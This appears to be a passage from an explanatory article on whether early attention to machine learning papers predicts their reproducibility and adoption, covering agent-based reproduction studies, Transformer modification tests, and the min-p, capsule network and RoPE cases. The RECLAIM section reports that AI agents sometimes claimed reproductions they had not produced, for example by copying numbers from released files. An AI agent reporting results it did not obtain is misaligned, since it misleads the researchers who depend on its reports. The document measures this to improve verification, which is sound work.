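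A second group of reproductions suggests the same conclusion. In *Can citations tell us about a paper's reproducibility?*, Obadage, Rajtmajer and Wu (2024) collected 145 attempts to reproduce 130 machine learning papers. Most attempts came from the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which participants test papers from leading conferences. They scored each paper by the share of its tested findings that the replicators reproduced, and gathered 41,244 passages from later papers that cite these works.

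The 89 papers with a perfect score had 37,203 citing passages, about 418 each, while the 38 papers with lower scores had 4,041, about 106 each. Reproducible papers therefore had about four times as many citing passages per paper, but part of the gap comes from how Obadage and colleagues built their sample. Because most attempts in the challenge had succeeded, they added 16 attempts, 11 of them failed, from a study of software that reads tables in documents. The papers on this narrow subject drew only about 100 passages per attempt. A few very famous papers among the 89 could also account for much of that group's average.

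They were mainly interested in what the passages said, and labeled 1,937 of them by hand. Of these, 8.1 percent suggested the cited work was reproducible, usually because the citing researchers had reused its code, data or ideas. Only 1.2 percent suggested a problem, and the rest were neutral. They then trained two models to label the whole collection. The table shows the simpler model's results for the three scores with enough data.

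| Share of findings reproduced | Papers | Positive passages | Negative passages | Positive share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 337 | 98 | 77 percent |
| Half | 12 | 669 | 147 | 82 percent |
| All | 89 | 14,521 | 2,064 | 88 percent |

The share of positive passages rises with reproducibility, and the second model gave a similar pattern. But three data points are too few to establish a trend, and Obadage and colleagues did not calculate a correlation. Even for papers that failed completely, about two thirds of the passages were neutral, and positive passages outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one among the rest. Among non-neutral passages, negative ones were about 1.8 times as common for the failed papers as for the fully reproduced ones, so a single complaint is only weak evidence of a problem.

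Reading the passages that cite a paper could still help someone judge it a year or two after it appeared, because researchers who reused its method have learned something that researchers who only mentioned it have not. It can't help in the first week, when there are no citing papers.

Other evidence from computational fields is weaker but mostly positive. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) scored the reproducibility of papers that use machine learning to predict which parts of a program contain errors. The scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.24 with citations per year. Under the assumption used in the GitHub stars calculation, the more reproducible of two papers would have more citations per year about 58 percent of the time.

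In systems biology, where researchers simulate the workings of cells, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models published between 2013 and 2020 received an average of 3.4 more citations, or about 30 percent more, than non-reproducible ones. The evidence was weaker when the analysis included models published from 2010 onward.

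### Shared code and data

Public code may explain some of the link between reproducibility and citations, because it makes a result easier to check and gives people a reason to use and cite the paper. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) compared papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Those with official public code had more than twice as many citations on average as those without any.

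Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, found a similar gap in research on AI for healthcare. They analyzed 528 papers from three specialized conferences and 2,082 from PubMed, published between 2018 and 2024. Papers that used public data and shared their code had 110 percent more citations than papers that did neither. But they did not rerun any results, and they identified code and data by searching each paper for words such as "GitHub" or the name of a well-known dataset. When they checked 30 papers by hand, the search was right about code in 87 percent and about public data in 77 percent. They note that the citation counts of papers with and without code overlap heavily, so an individual author might not notice a difference.

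Neither comparison shows that openness causes the extra citations or that open papers are more often right. Well-known groups may release code more often, and authors may put more effort into the code for their best work. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* found rising openness at the Brazilian conference but no robust citation advantage for open papers after excluding a few outlying papers on Portuguese language processing.

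Whether a paper has code is still useful to know because readers can check on the day it comes out, while citations take months to accumulate. If much of the link between citations and reproducibility comes from code, checking for code directly is also more reliable.

### Reproduction by AI agents

AI agents now make it possible to test many more papers. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers chose in advance one result that represents the central claim, usually from the least demanding experiment that still supports it. For example, one paper reports 79.42 percent accuracy on a set of satellite images, and an agent succeeds if an experiment it ran itself gives that score, within a tolerance.

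Each agent received the paper, whatever its authors had released, and up to 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. A separate language model then checked the logs to see where every number had come from, because agents sometimes report results they didn't produce, such as numbers copied from a file the authors had released. In 400 attempts, the agents claimed 128 successes and the checker confirmed 73. Salunkhe and colleagues also had people grade the same runs, and the human verdicts agreed fairly well with the model's.

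| What the authors released | Papers | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 14 (41 percent) |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27 percent) |
| No code, but public data | 33 | 5 (15 percent) |

The drop from 41 to 15 percent suggests that code makes a large difference, although the papers in each row also differ in other ways. The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance.

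The failures are weak evidence about whether the papers are right. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote the method itself and never checked any part of it against the numbers in the paper. In another 76, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether those mismatches came from the agent, a different random seed, the hardware or an error in the paper, because no person repeated the experiments on the same machines. Each agent also had only one try per paper.

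Comparing the 15 percent with Raff's 64 percent therefore doesn't show that newer papers are less reliable. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and the strongest of those models would probably do better. The failed runs also used on average only 29 percent of their computing budget, so the agents usually stopped long before it ran out. A successful reproduction is much more informative than a failed one because it shows that an outsider can obtain the result. Each confirmed reproduction cost about $66, so a small research group could afford to check hundreds of papers.

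Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger effort from the summer of 2026. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents to test 2,226 papers from ICML, another leading machine learning conference. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers and every tested claim in 12 percent (266 papers). In 23 percent, at least one claim appeared to be false or was in dispute. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so many of these verdicts are provisional.

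A search found no 2025 or 2026 study that compares reproduction results with early attention. The audit of software defect papers comes closest, but it uses citations per year, not counts from a paper's first weeks. Salunkhe and colleagues measured reproduction, as did the ICML event, but neither related it to attention.

Most of the data for such a study now exist. A researcher could take the papers that agents have tested, look up how many stars and citations each had two weeks after it appeared, and see whether the most noticed papers succeeded more often. The 100 papers in RECLAIM would probably be too few. The best agent overall reproduced 27 of them. If the success rate were 32 percent for the more noticed half and 22 percent for the other half, a study of that size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. A study of the 2,226 ICML papers would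 almost certainly detect a ten-point gap.

Such a study could easily be misleading, however. Participants in an open event may prefer well-known papers or work harder on them. Agents also have an advantage on popular papers, because the models may have seen the code, discussions of it and other people's versions of it during training. Salunkhe and colleagues warn that a remembered fix would count as a reproduction in their benchmark. Attention would then appear to predict which results hold up, when it had only made some papers easier for the agent to reproduce. A fair test would use papers that appeared after the model's training data ends, assign them to agents at random, and record their early attention before anyone tried to reproduce them.

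## Do the most noticed ideas end up in the strongest AI models?

Nobody seems to have measured whether the most noticed ideas are more likely than others to be used in the strongest AI models. The available evidence is indirect. Most proposed changes to the Transformer bring little or no gain when others test them, and most of those that developers adopt save only a modest amount of computation.

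### From a paper to a large model

Developers usually try a new idea in small models first, because a full training run costs too much to risk on an unproven method. They rewrite the method for their own code and train two models with the same recipe, one with the method and one without. If the method wins, they repeat the comparison at larger sizes. The gain transfers if it persists in the developers' model, which differs from the one in the original paper.

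A widely noticed method can fail to reach the strongest AI models for several reasons. The developers' model may already solve the same problem in another way. The method may need settings that harm the rest of the model, or run so slowly on the developers' chips that the slowdown outweighs the benefit. It may also work in a small model but make a larger one unstable.

Hyper-Connections, which a September 2024 preprint proposed, show how much an idea can change on the way. A Transformer is a stack of layers, and a residual connection adds each layer's input to its output so that information can pass up the stack unaltered. Hyper-Connections replace this single channel with several parallel ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the rule. If X holds the channels before a layer F, then after it they become

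BX + C·F(AX)

where A, B and C are weights that the model learns. Because B acts again at every layer, its effects compound. If it strengthened the signal by 5 percent each time, the signal would be almost 19 times stronger after 60 layers. DeepSeek found that training often became numerically unstable when it stacked many such layers.

*mHC* (2025) introduced a fix that requires every entry of B to be zero or more and every row and column to sum to 1. B then only averages the channels, so it can't amplify them, however deep the model is. The idea reached a strong model in this revised form, when DeepSeek used it in its V4 models. The V4 report appeared 21 months after the original preprint.

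### The 2021 test

By 2021 researchers had published many improvements to the Transformer, but the most widely used models included few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tried to find out why. They built more than 40 variants in one Google codebase and compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters. They used the same training settings for nearly every variant and tried to match the standard model's size or amount of computation. They tested the models on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

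Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were usually minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the study used. One success was RMSNorm, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a model in a steady range. Another was SwiGLU, which lets one part of a layer control how much of another part gets through. It raised the score on a set of language understanding tests from 71.7 to 76.0, but the test was not fully independent, because SwiGLU's inventor, Noam Shazeer, co-wrote the study.

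Narang and colleagues checked whether they had caused the failures themselves. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and the six who replied found it correct. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which had performed poorly. The best reduced its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 2.40 to 2.265, but the standard model had reached 2.182 without similar tuning. They suspected that many published gains depend on details of the original code.

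### The 2026 update

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with different changes and larger models. They describe 20 modifications, but one is the unchanged baseline, so they tested 19 changes.

Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and the general design of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Zhao and colleagues trained every model on the same 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, with the same optimizer and learning rate. They then averaged each model's scores on 12 downstream tests of abilities such as reading comprehension and common sense. They preferred this average to loss because a small increase in loss can come with a large drop in ability. For example, the model with Sigmoid Attention, which changes how a model weighs earlier words, had a loss only 2.4 percent above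 the baseline's but scored 16 points lower on the tests.

To measure how much the score varies by chance, they trained the baseline with three random seeds. It scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent, an average of 48.29 with a standard deviation of 0.208 points. A gain of a few tenths of a point could therefore easily be chance.

Their best result, Softpick, changes attention, the part of each layer that determines which earlier words matter. Normally a function called softmax gives every word a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1. Softpick subtracts the average weight from each and sets negative results to zero. With four words weighted 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, the average is 0.25, so the new weights are 0.35, 0.05, 0 and 0, and the last two words contribute nothing.

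Softpick scored 49.22, which is 0.93 points, or 4.47 standard deviations, above the baseline. QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers that attention compares, scored about 0.53 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, above it. Chance would produce a gap as large as QK-Norm's only about once in 80 tests (p = 0.012). But Zhao and colleagues ran 19 tests, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, 19 useless changes would produce at least one false positive 62 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. After the correction, Softpick's gain is still significant (p = 0.00015), but QK-Norm's is not (p = 0.23).

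Of the 19 changes, six scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. Softpick and HybridNorm were the only two of the six improvements that remained after the correction. HybridNorm moves one of the normalization steps in each layer.

Two may be too high a count, because the calculation treats 0.208 as exact, although three runs give only a rough idea of how much scores vary. HybridNorm's result comes from a single run, and once that uncertainty is included, luck would produce a gap as large as its own about one time in nine, even before any correction. Softpick has better support because Zhao and colleagues trained it three times. Comparing those runs with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, or 0.10 after multiplying by 19. They describe this test as unaffected by the number of methods, but they chose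 Softpick for extra runs because it was the strongest change of its kind, so the correction still seems appropriate.

They then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. With HybridNorm, training broke down in three runs with different seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Training also broke down with Hyper-Connections and with SSMax, another change to attention.

The rest of the 3-billion-parameter results are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. All seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and each gain was larger than at 1.2 billion parameters. These successes aren't independent, because three of the seven changes include QK-Norm and all were measured against a single baseline run. If that run was unlucky, all seven look better than they are, but a typical unlucky run would explain only a few tenths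 of a point. The ranking also changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth and a combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU, rising from seventh to first.

Zhao and colleagues warn that their set is neither complete nor a random sample. They chose changes to cover the main parts of the Transformer, and included only those with at least one published evaluation on a model with half a billion parameters or more. The share that worked may therefore be different for published ideas in general.

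They also did not tune any method, to keep the comparison equal, which disadvantages methods that need a different learning rate or a more gradual start than the baseline. They simplified some implementations too. Their version of Hyper-Connections left out part of the published design because their shared code could not support it. Since DeepSeek trained much larger models with a stabilized version, the breakdown may reflect the simplified version more than the idea.

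### Honours and test results

Current citation totals don't show early attention, so the table lists the test results with the conference that accepted each paper, if Zhao and colleagues give one. Gains are in percentage points relative to the baseline of the same size.

| Change | Year | Conference listed | Gain at 1.2 billion | Gain at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 2020 | EMNLP Findings | +0.5 | +1.4 |
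| Sandwich Norm | 2021 | NeurIPS | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| LayerScale | 2021 | ICCV | -0.9 | Not tested |
| ReLU² | 2022 | ICML | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Hyper-Connections | 2024 | None | -2.0 | Failed to train |
| Selective Attention | 2024 | None | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Differential Transformer | 2024 | None | -0.5 | Not tested |
| Value-Residual | 2025 | ACL | +0.2 | Not tested |
| HybridNorm | 2025 | NeurIPS | +0.7 | Failed to train |
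| Softpick | 2025 | None | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Gated Attention, with QK-Norm | 2025 | NeurIPS | +0.3 | Not tested |

A paper marked "None" may still have been accepted by a conference, since reference lists often cite the preprint even after acceptance. A paper may also have earned its honour for something other than the idea in question. Sandwich Norm, for example, was one component of a paper about generating images from text.

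Three of the seven changes with a listed conference gained at both sizes, as did two of the four without one. Eleven cases are too few to tell whether conference acceptance is useless or fairly useful as a guide to transfer.

The Differential Transformer computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other, which is meant to cancel attention to irrelevant words. It scored 0.5 points below the baseline, a gap that is not significant after correction, so the result shows no sign of a gain. Zhao and colleagues trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, which may be too short to show the benefit of filtering out distractions.

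QK-Norm has the clearest record of adoption. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, found it in the reports and code of two open models, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. Qwen3's developers wrote that they added it to keep training stable. It was easy to adopt, since Qwen3's attention code in a widely used software library differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from a switch that is off by default. Qwen3 came five years after the original 2020 paper on QK-Norm. Its report cites a 2023 paper on a large vision model for the idea instead, so counting citations to the original would miss part of the idea's influence.

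### What Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 contain

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. All are in pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. Barnett took them from the developers' reports on these models and their predecessors, and chose them because developers had used them, not because they were highly cited.

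| Kind of innovation | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading training across many chips | 9 | ZeRO, which avoids storing duplicate data |
| Model design | 8 | The Transformer, RMSNorm, SwiGLU |
| Cheaper or faster computation | 7 | FlashAttention |
| Training methods | 6 | AdamW |
| Data and tokens | 4 | Removing duplicate lines of text |
| Scaling laws | 2 | Chinchilla, on how to divide a budget between model size and data |

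Sixteen of the 36 are about using hardware well, and 13 give the same mathematical result as an older method while using less time or memory. They may attract little attention, like the hypothetical paper on how data moves between chips, though Barnett did not measure attention.

Nineteen of the 36 ideas had also been public for more than two years when Meta published its Llama 3 report in July 2024. Companies produced 29 of the 36 and universities produced seven. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU and RMSNorm, which had done well in the 2021 test. Mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token, also did well in that test, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a form of it. Zhao and colleagues wrongly describe Llama 3's design as QK-Norm with GeGLU. The catalogue lists SwiGLU for Llama 3 and does not list QK-Norm.

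A list of adopted ideas can't show how well attention predicts adoption, because it leaves out the ideas that developers ignored. Suppose that 30 of the 36 adopted ideas had been among the 1,000 most noticed papers of their time. Five in six adopted ideas would then have been popular, but only 3 percent of the popular papers would have been adopted. Someone reading a popular new paper needs the 3 percent figure to judge its chance of adoption.

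Adoption is also weak evidence that an idea works. Türkoğlu examined a random sample of 40 reports on open models and counted 73 claims that some part of the design or training was new. Only 19 of these claims had a controlled comparison that kept model size, data and tokens the same. Another 20 had a comparison that also changed other things, and 34 had no comparison. *DeepSeek-V4* makes three such claims, including one for its modified Hyper-Connections, and gives a controlled comparison for none of them. The developers may have run private tests or relied on earlier papers. Language models classified the claims for this review. A program confirmed that every quotation was real, but no person had checked the models' judgments.

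Developers also copy one another. In the software library that Türkoğlu studied, 47 model designs take code for at least one core block from Llama. This partly reflects how the library's maintainers prefer to write code. But once a popular model includes a component, other developers may copy it without testing it again, much as papers collect citations because they already have many. Ten models using SwiGLU is therefore weaker evidence that it works well than separate tests by ten teams would be.

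### How large the gains were

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much adopted ideas contributed. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older one. They expressed gains in terms of training computation, so a 2× gain means reaching the same performance with half the computation. The figures below come from a 2026 revision of the paper.

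| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GeLU, an earlier activation function | 1.17× |
| RoPE, a way to encode word order | The original Transformer's method | 1.44× |
| RMSNorm before each part of a layer | RMSNorm after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older ones | Less than 1.05× |

These gains do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, they measured a combined gain of 1.33×, far below the 3.55× predicted from the separate results. One reason may be that an old part fits badly into a modern design, which makes the new part look more valuable than it was when developers first adopted it. A forecaster who multiplies the gains from several popular papers would therefore overestimate progress even if every paper were correct.

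Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress between 2012 and 2023 totaled about 3,360×, mostly from two changes. Replacing LSTMs, an earlier kind of language model, with Transformers contributed 352×, and Chinchilla's rule for dividing training compute between model size and data contributed 3.7×. Everything else they counted, including a rough 2× for mixture of experts, contributed about 2.6×. Because gains multiply, they compared shares on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes make up 88 percent of the total.

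The 352× figure is an extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of up to 29 million parameters and extended the trend to 2023 training budgets, which were around 100,000 times larger than those of their biggest experiments. Changing the gap between the two trend lines by a quarter in either direction puts the total anywhere from 485× to about 35,900×. The ranking of the changes is more reliable than the size of the total, since the two large changes still accounted for most of the progress in these checks.

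The Transformer's advantage also grew with scale. It was 7.9× at a modest level of performance, 29× at a more demanding one, and an estimated 77× at the budgets of 2017. A small experiment would have shown that the Transformer was a useful improvement, but not that it was the most important one of the decade. Readers in a paper's first week usually see only experiments at the scale its authors could afford, so even experts may be unable to recognize the next change of this kind. There have also been too few such changes to test whether early attention predicts them.

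This measure leaves out some progress. It does not count 13 of Barnett's 36 innovations because they perform equivalent calculations faster or with less memory. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning produced large gains in reasoning.

### What companies do not publish

Almost everything known about which ideas get adopted comes from open models, which are not the strongest. DeepSeek estimated that its best V4 model trailed the leading closed models by about three to six months. The companies behind the closed models do not publish full designs, and Barnett lists their absence as a limitation of the catalogue.

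As a result, outsiders will wrongly count some ideas as failures. Suppose a closed model uses 12 published ideas, and only five of them also appear in open models. An outsider would record five successes and seven failures. Outsiders can also make the opposite error. If a company tests a celebrated method at great expense, finds that it doesn't help, and tells nobody, researchers who see only the papers will keep citing the method.

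The evidence from open models understates the value of attention if companies adopt the most noticed ideas without saying so. If they instead rely mainly on their own discoveries, public attention may have little to do with what makes the strongest models better. No public evidence settles which is closer to the truth, although Barnett's catalogue shows that in-house ideas matter even among open developers. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, though that share may be inflated because developers tend to cite their own work.

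Developers had already used some of these ideas in a leading open model before outsiders could like, star or cite them, so early attention could not have predicted their adoption. Multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it writes, first appeared in the report on DeepSeek-V2, a model that already used it. The scaling laws that Meta used to plan Llama 3 first appeared in the Llama 3 report.

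## What did early attention show in well-known machine learning cases?

Averages over thousands of papers don't show how attention guided or misled people in particular cases. The table sorts six famous results by how much attention they received in their first year and by what happened later. A result counts as a success if outsiders confirmed its main claim and other developers built on it.

| | Succeeded | Fell short |
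|---|---|---|
| Much early attention | AlphaGo Zero (2017), the Transformer (2017) | Capsule networks (2017), min-p (2024), the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025) |
| Little early attention | Perhaps RoPE (2021) | No famous cases |

Several of these placements are debatable. The dates don't support the common description of the Transformer as a neglected paper. RoPE may have had a quiet start, but some developers noticed it immediately. Part of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's result held up in testing, but the explanation for it did not.

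### Min-p

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler limits which tokens can be chosen. Raising the temperature makes text livelier by flattening the probabilities, but it also makes nonsense more likely. A common remedy, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90 percent. Min-p instead drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

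*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sentence about rainbows that should continue with the word "light". At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent. At temperature 3, this falls to 34.4 percent, and many unlikely words share most of the rest. Top-p raises "light" only to 38.2 percent. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 removes everything below 3.44 percent, leaving "light" at 80.9 percent and "sunlight" at 19.1 percent.

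Baker shared min-p with hobbyists who run open models, and popular software libraries added it. The preprint appeared in July 2024. In the version they submitted to ICLR, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that more than 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p and that these had a total of 1.1 million stars. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to the 2025 conference and was chosen for an oral presentation, a distinction for roughly the top 1 percent.

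*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) found that three of the four reviewers of the original min-p paper praised the method's adoption, as did the area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews. One reviewer called the number of repositories "very impressive", and the area chair quoted that remark.

The figures were wrong. Eight leading language model projects, including the most popular libraries, had about 453,000 stars between them in March 2025, less than half of what the submission claimed for min-p alone. Nguyen and colleagues had searched GitHub for the method's name, which matched a lot of unrelated code. They withdrew both numbers before the final version, but the scores and the oral stood. (Schaeffer and colleagues give the withdrawn figure as 49,000 in their abstract, but the passage they quote says 54,000.)

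The replacement figure has a similar flaw. Nguyen and colleagues now list 12 projects that offer min-p, with 668,000 stars in total by May 2025. Hugging Face Transformers and Ollama, two general tools for running models, account for 43 percent of those stars. People gave the stars to the tools as a whole, and adding a sampler takes only a few lines of code. The list shows that min-p is widely available, but not how many people use it.

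Schaeffer and colleagues also reanalyzed the human evaluation, in which 54 people rated short stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p "consistently scored higher" than top-p, but they had left out the third of the scores that were for plain sampling with no cutoff, and had pooled all the settings in one statistical test. Half of the settings used a top-p value of 0.1, which usually leaves only one or a few eligible words, so the three stories in a set come out very similar. Based on the published averages, min-p led top-p by about 3.2 points in those settings and 0.4 points in the others.

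In the settings with more reasonable values, min-p scored higher than its two rivals in all 12 comparisons, but by more than half a point in only two. After correction for the number of tests, only its lead over plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. Min-p's quality score at that temperature was 7.57, below the 7.96 that plain sampling earned at temperature 1. Everyone also rated the same three stories for each setting, so a lead could come from an unusually good story rather than a better sampler, however many people took part.

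The strongest evidence against a general advantage for min-p is an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Schaeffer and colleagues tested nine models, each before and after its final training stage, with four samplers, 31 temperatures, up to six cutoff values per sampler and three random seeds. For each sampler, they drew the same number of settings at random, kept the best score, and averaged over 150 repeats, so no sampler had more chances than another to find a good setting. By contrast, when Nguyen and colleagues had a language model judge creative writing, they tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p and ten times as many as for plain sampling.

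According to Schaeffer's blog post on the dispute (2025), with equal tuning the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 model versions, and top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts were in the wrong format for most of the models. A rerun gave nearly identical results, except that min-p did better for two versions of Google's Gemma 2.

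Nguyen and colleagues' own benchmark scores support this. With Mistral 7B, the best GSM8K score in their main comparison was 36.09 percent for top-p and 35.18 for min-p. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, the best scores were 29.02 for top-p and 29.18 for min-p. Min-p's large leads come at high temperatures. On GPQA at temperature 2, for example, min-p scored 26.34 percent and top-p scored 6.47. But GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent, and at that temperature min-p kept the model's answers readable without making them much better than guesses.

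Nguyen and colleagues replied by correcting some points but kept their conclusions. They added the missing scores and ran a second human study, which they say reinforced the first. They also cite outside tests by the developers of a rival sampler and Ilya Gusev's evaluation of creative writing. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the second study differently, because min-p led only in conditions where every sampler scored worse than it did in other conditions.

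Schaeffer and colleagues agree with min-p's proponents that it may help at high temperatures, and the evidence supports that narrower claim. They ran their large experiment on one mathematics test, which provides little evidence about fiction, and they acknowledge that new evidence could change their conclusions. But nothing published so far shows that min-p produces better text than a well-tuned rival, which is the claim ICLR appeared to reward.

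Min-p has continued to spread. *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (Schaeffer, 2026) describes a NeurIPS 2025 prize-winning paper that used min-p to try to make models' answers more varied. The answers stayed similar, and the paper concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer objects that we can learn little from this, since nobody had shown that min-p increases variety. An ICLR 2026 oral then used min-p as one of its main baselines. As of April 2026, conferences had rejected the critique several times. This is one party's account, but it shows how long a mistaken early signal can last. The investigation behind the critique began because a doctoral student had spent three months trying to improve on min-p.

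### Capsule networks

In October 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton of Google posted a new design for image recognition called capsule networks. Ordinary image networks detect features such as edges and textures but handle the spatial relations between them less well. Capsule networks use small groups of neurons that also encode properties such as an object's position and size, and a procedure called dynamic routing determines which later group receives each group's output.

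Geoffrey Hinton's work on capsules drew attention quickly, partly because he had helped to start the boom in deep learning. On 13 November, *Dynamic routing between capsules* (2017), a post on the research-paper blog The Morning Paper, mentioned "big excitement". *Wired* had already covered the idea by then. On 29 November, the University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017) quoted him as telling the *New York Times*, "History is going to repeat itself," to which he added, "I think."

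Doubts were also public that autumn. One press story, *'Godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI* (2017), reported Hinton's own caution about large datasets. In December, *Capsule Network Performance on Complex Data* (2017) noted that nobody yet knew how well capsules would classify anything harder than MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that many simple methods already recognized almost perfectly.

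Capsule networks failed on larger images. *Learning with Capsules* (2022) reports that they ran much more slowly than ordinary image networks and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes. Faster routing didn't solve this, because the step in which capsules vote on what they see also takes a lot of computation. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter et al., 2023) found that no one had scaled the design to datasets of reasonable size. It also challenged the central idea that a capsule network breaks an image down into a tree of objects and their parts.

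Air Street Press' *who remembers capsule networks* adds that capsules were hard to tune and lacked the pretrained models that users of ordinary networks could start from. Researchers might have accepted these drawbacks for better results, but capsules did not improve results enough in practice, while ordinary networks kept improving with more data and better hardware.

The capsule paper had more than 5,600 citations by 2024, and Noor (2025), in *Are Capsule Networks Still Relevant or Headed for the Trash?*, was still considering whether the idea had a future. The paper is among the most cited of its year, but it has had little effect on the strongest systems. Many of the citations probably come from researchers who tried to make capsules work, or who listed them as an alternative to their own method. Early attention correctly predicted that people would study the idea.

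### The Transformer's early reception

Google researchers posted *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, on 12 June 2017. It was a poster at NeurIPS that December, like most papers accepted there. People often cite this as evidence that the field overlooked the paper, but it shows only that the organizers did not choose it for a talk.

Dated sources show that people noticed *Attention Is All You Need* early. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, included it in his June 2017 newsletter, a monthly list of notable reading. On 31 August, Google promoted it on its research blog in *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), which presented the design as particularly well suited to understanding language. According to Air Street Press, most commenters in the first discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were interested or admiring, but some did not understand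 the paper and others expected it to be out of date within months. Air Street Press does not date the thread, so it is weaker evidence about the first weeks.

Air Street Press is probably right that the wider AI community took a while to grasp the Transformer paper's importance, but the delay was short. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the Transformer in June 2018, and Google released BERT, another very influential Transformer, that October. By then, 16 months after the paper appeared, an observer would have had little doubt that the design mattered.

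"Attention Is All You Need" also gave readers better reasons for confidence than the capsule paper. The Transformer beat the best existing systems on a standard English-to-German translation test, took much less time to train, and could process the words of a sentence in parallel, which suits modern chips. Capsules were slow and had done well mainly on small, easy images. Both papers came from Google and appeared at the same conference, yet the general press that autumn was excited about capsules. The test results in the two papers would have been a better guide than the publicity.

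### RoPE

RoPE encodes word order in a Transformer by rotating the numbers that represent each word by an angle that depends on the word's position. Jianlin Su, a researcher at a Chinese company, described it on his Chinese-language blog and posted an English preprint with colleagues in April 2021. The work did not come from a famous laboratory, and it took more than two years to appear in a journal. RoPE is now a standard part of open language models, including Meta's Llama family. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain from using it, which supports that choice.

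The people best placed to judge RoPE noticed it immediately, despite what looks like a quiet start. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open models, published a detailed explanation and its own experiments in the same month as the preprint. Its members then built RoPE into GPT-J, a widely used open model released in June 2021. Google used it in 2022 in PaLM, one of the largest language models of its time.

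RoPE's early attention was therefore narrow. Whether it was also low in total depends on star and citation counts from April and May 2021, which the usual story leaves out. A forecaster who counted likes might have missed RoPE, but one who watched which new ideas model builders were testing for themselves would have found it within weeks. Such testing is a more demanding signal than a like or a star, because a builder who adopts a bad component has to live with the results.

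### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company based in Singapore, announced a model that seemed to reason with just 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading language models. Sapient had trained it on only about 1,000 examples and reported a score of about 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that had long been difficult for AI. The company credited a design inspired by the brain, in which one module plans slowly while another works quickly on details. The claim spread widely on X and YouTube.

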